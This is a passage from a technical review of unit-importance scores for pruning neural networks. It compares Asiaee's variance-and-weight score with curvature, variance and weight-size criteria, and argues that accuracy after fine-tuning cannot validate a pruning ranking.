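Asiaee also derives a score that needs no labels. It measures the squared change in the logits, the class scores before their conversion into probabilities. Replacing unit j with its mean changes the logits by Wⱼ times the difference between the mean and the unit's output. The average squared change is

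scoreⱼ = Var(aⱼ) · ‖Wⱼ‖²,

where ‖Wⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared outgoing weights. A unit scores low if it hardly varies or if the next layer hardly uses it. In the last hidden layer this formula is exact. Further back, it generally measures only the disturbance to the next layer's inputs.

The simpler score worked better than the one based on the curvature of the loss. On a network for handwritten digits, Asiaee kept 256 of 512 units and swapped about half of the kept units between two images. The reduced network predicted the same class as the original in 78.2% of tests with the simpler score and 73.2% with the curvature-based one. This may be because the loss has almost no curvature on images that the network classifies confidently, so those images barely affect the curvature-based score, even though swapping units can make the network much less certain about them.

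### Removing several units together

Both methods rank units one at a time and then replace the lowest-ranked ones together. The total squared change in the logits is the sum of the separate scores plus 2 Cov(aⱼ, a_k) Wⱼ·W_k for each pair of replaced units. These pair terms can be large. Suppose two units always give the same output, with variance 1, and each has a single outgoing weight of 1 to the same logit. Each unit scores 1, but replacing both gives a total squared change of 4. If the weights are instead 1 and −1, the units' contributions cancel, so replacing both doesn't change the logit.

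Asiaee measured how much such pairs matter in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using random groups of 32 units from a layer of 256. The terms for pairs made up 0.849 of the curvature matrix's Frobenius norm. This implies that a typical pair term was about 0.29 times as large as a typical single-unit term. The pair terms still make up most of the norm because the matrix has 992 of them and only 32 single-unit terms.

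Rescoring the remaining units partway through removal reduces the problem. When Asiaee removed half the layer in two steps, using the curvature-based score, agreement rose from 0.584 to 0.614. Importance drifts similarly in language models. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (Salim, Rinartha and colleagues, 2026) compared the importance of the surviving structures before and after pruning. The rank correlation was 0.95 to 0.98 after 10% of the structures were removed and 0.69 to 0.77 after 50% were removed.

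### From logit error to agreement

Small logit errors guarantee a certain interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which both models give the same answer. Suppose the network's preferred class leads every other class by more than 2ε, and no logit differs between the two models by more than ε. The leader can lose at most ε and a rival can gain at most ε, so the smaller model chooses the same class. The models can disagree only if the lead is small or an error is large, which gives Asiaee's certificate:

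agreement ≥ 1 − M(2ε) − D/ε².

M(2ε) is the share of tests in which the lead is at most 2ε, and D is the average squared logit error, summed over the classes. The last term comes from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average. If the lead is at most 4 in 5% of tests and D is 0.2, then choosing ε = 2 guarantees agreement of at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 90%. If D is 2, the guarantee falls to 45%, and if D is 4, it is useless because it falls below zero.

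With constant replacements in the last hidden layer, swapping the kept units doesn't change D. The kept units make the same contribution to both models' logits, so the error comes only from the replaced units, which the swap doesn't change. A researcher can therefore measure D on ordinary images. Swapping does change the leads, because a mixture of two images' activations often doesn't clearly favour any class. This is probably why agreement falls when a test swaps more units at once.

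Switching off a kept unit in that layer also changes each logit by the same amount in both models. The smaller model can still predict the wrong drop in accuracy if its logits were wrong before the unit was switched off.

### The scaling test

A ReLU network can be rewritten without changing what it computes. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels this. Every prediction stays the same, but the unit's variance does not:

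| | Original unit | Rescaled unit |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the output | 4 | 400 |
| Squared norm of the outgoing weights | 1 | 0.01 |
| Score | 4 | 4 |

Asiaee rescaled each unit by its own random factor, selected units again and compared the two selections. The overlap is the number of units kept both times divided by the number kept at least once. Selections by variance had an overlap of 0.346, close to the 0.333 expected for two random halves of a layer, while selections by the score were identical.

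The change also made the reduced models worse. In an earlier test on the digit network, with factors between 0.01 and 100, agreement for variance-based selection fell from 0.776 to 0.592, compared with 0.554 for random selection. Asiaee proves that suitable factors can put units with non-zero variance into any order by variance without changing the network's predictions.

This result undermines an experiment by Narendra and colleagues, who removed filters from VGG19, ResNet32 and LeNet5 in decreasing order of variance, plotted the accuracy, and concluded that variance appears to be a good measure of a filter's importance. A rescaled copy of VGG19 would classify every image identically but could have a completely different removal order, so the order depends partly on the scale that training gave each filter. Accuracy also falls eventually in any order of removal, but Narendra and colleagues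 don't describe a comparison with increasing or random order.

Variance can still work adequately in a network that has not been rescaled. On the original digit network, it gave agreement of 0.951 with 384 units kept and 0.776 with 256, compared with 0.952 and 0.782 for the score. Neither difference was statistically significant. Training apparently left the units on similar enough scales for variance to work.

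Narendra and colleagues' published ranking doesn't use variance, and rescaling a filter would mostly leave it unchanged. If a filter's norm becomes ten times larger, ordinary linear regression makes its coefficients in the next layer's equations ten times smaller, so the predicted effect of switching it off is the same. Ridge regression and LASSO penalise large coefficients, so their predictions could change. The squared error of the filter's own equation would grow a hundredfold, which is another reason to distrust error figures averaged over filters. Rescaling also leaves the paper's binary summary unchanged if σ is the standard deviation, but it can flip the bits if σ is the variance, which is how the paper defines it.

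Measured ablation effects pass the test automatically. Molchanov and colleagues' estimate also passes, because the derivative shrinks as the output grows. Rankings by the size of a filter's weights fail it. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) proposes ranking individual weights by a measure based on products of weights along whole paths through the network. The factors of 10 and 1/10 cancel in these products.

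### Agreement on CIFAR-10

On the CIFAR-10 network, Asiaee's score chose better units than random selection did:

| Units kept | Agreement, selected by score | Agreement, selected at random |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.858 | 0.723 |
| 50% | 0.675 | 0.538 |
| 25% | 0.483 | 0.378 |

These results are evidence for the ranking, because the score beats random selection at every size and the models were not retrained, which could have hidden the difference. However, the score did only slightly better than variance on this network. The results are much weaker evidence that the smaller models can replace the network. With a quarter of the units, the smaller model and the network give different answers in more than half the tests.

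Affine replacement should in principle do better than constant replacement, since a constant is a special case of an affine function, but the results were mixed. On the digit network with 64 of 512 units kept, affine functions of 16 kept units raised agreement by 5 percentage points and accuracy by 6, though they also moved the class probabilities much further from the original network's. On CIFAR-10 with half the units kept, agreement was about 0.26, compared with 0.675 for constants. Choosing each function's input units (its "parents", at most 16) at random worked as well as choosing the most correlated units. Before fine-tuning (brief retraining), affine replacement left some image classifiers with an accuracy of 2.6% to 4.4%.

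The interchange test puts affine functions at a disadvantage. Suppose two units always have equal outputs, and the smaller model replaces the second with a₂ := a₁. Both units output 1 on the base image and 3 on the source image. Replacing the first unit's base output with its source output gives (3, 1) in the network, because units in the same layer don't affect each other, but (3, 3) in the smaller model. The image causes both outputs, whereas the affine equation treats one output as a cause of the other. This can lower agreement under swaps, but it doesn't explain the collapse in ordinary accuracy, which is measured without swaps.

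### Pruning as a test of rankings

Researchers often test an importance ranking by removing the lowest-ranked units, fine-tuning the network and reporting its final accuracy. In Asiaee's test on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, networks pruned at random were as accurate after fine-tuning as those pruned by the causal scores. The highest accuracy in the comparison, 85.30%, came from a randomly pruned network. Random selection had done clearly worse than the causal score in the agreement tests on CIFAR-10.

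Fine-tuning can hide enormous differences between selections. Berisha and colleagues removed half the hidden units from DeiT-Base's fully connected blocks by three criteria and then fine-tuned for ten passes through the training data:

| Criterion | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 0.4% | 78.9% |
| Sensitivity of the loss (SNIP) | 53.2% | 80.4% |
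| Variance, with means folded in | 66.4% | 81.0% |

The gap between the best and worst criteria shrank from 66 points to about 2. The order stayed the same, so the final accuracies still contained some information about the selections. But someone who saw only the last column could easily conclude that ranking by weight size works nearly as well as the other criteria, even though it had initially ruined the network's accuracy.

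In large language models, adjusting the weights that remain after pruning can almost close the gap between selection criteria. Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, removed half the individual weights of Qwen-2.5-72B and then adjusted the rest, block by block, to reproduce the original activations. Before the adjustment, average accuracy was 51.1% with selection by weight size and 69.3% with Wanda, a criterion that also uses the activations. Afterwards, the figures were 69.0% and 69.9%. The gap did not close in the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, where it was 3.5 points before the adjustment and 3.8 after.

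A ranking that seems informed can even do worse than random selection. *Recovering from Random Pruning* compared criteria on a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, fine-tuning after pruning each layer. With half the filters removed, accuracy was 56.9% for random selection, 59.3% for selection by weight size and 54.3% for a criterion based on derivatives of the loss. The paper attributes the recovery to the network's plasticity and recommends also measuring the damage before fine-tuning.

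The details of retraining can matter more than the pruning criterion. In *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, Li, Adamczewski and colleagues (2022) compared six importance measures under the same conditions and found no clear winner, while longer fine-tuning strongly affected the results. (Their "random" pruning chose only the number of channels in each layer at random, and used an importance measure to choose which channels.) *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) reports that whether researchers conclude that pruning has any value depends largely on the learning rate they use in fine-tuning.

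Accuracy after retraining therefore cannot validate a ranking of filters. The ranking describes the network with its present weights, and retraining changes those weights. If good, bad and random selections all lead to similar accuracy, we would expect high final accuracy whether the ranking is right or wrong.

A more informative test removes equal numbers of top-ranked, bottom-ranked and random filters from each layer and measures accuracy on new images before any retraining. All removed filters should be replaced in the same way, because folding in the mean for one group and using zero for another could produce a gap as large as the 40-point difference that folding made in DeiT-Base.
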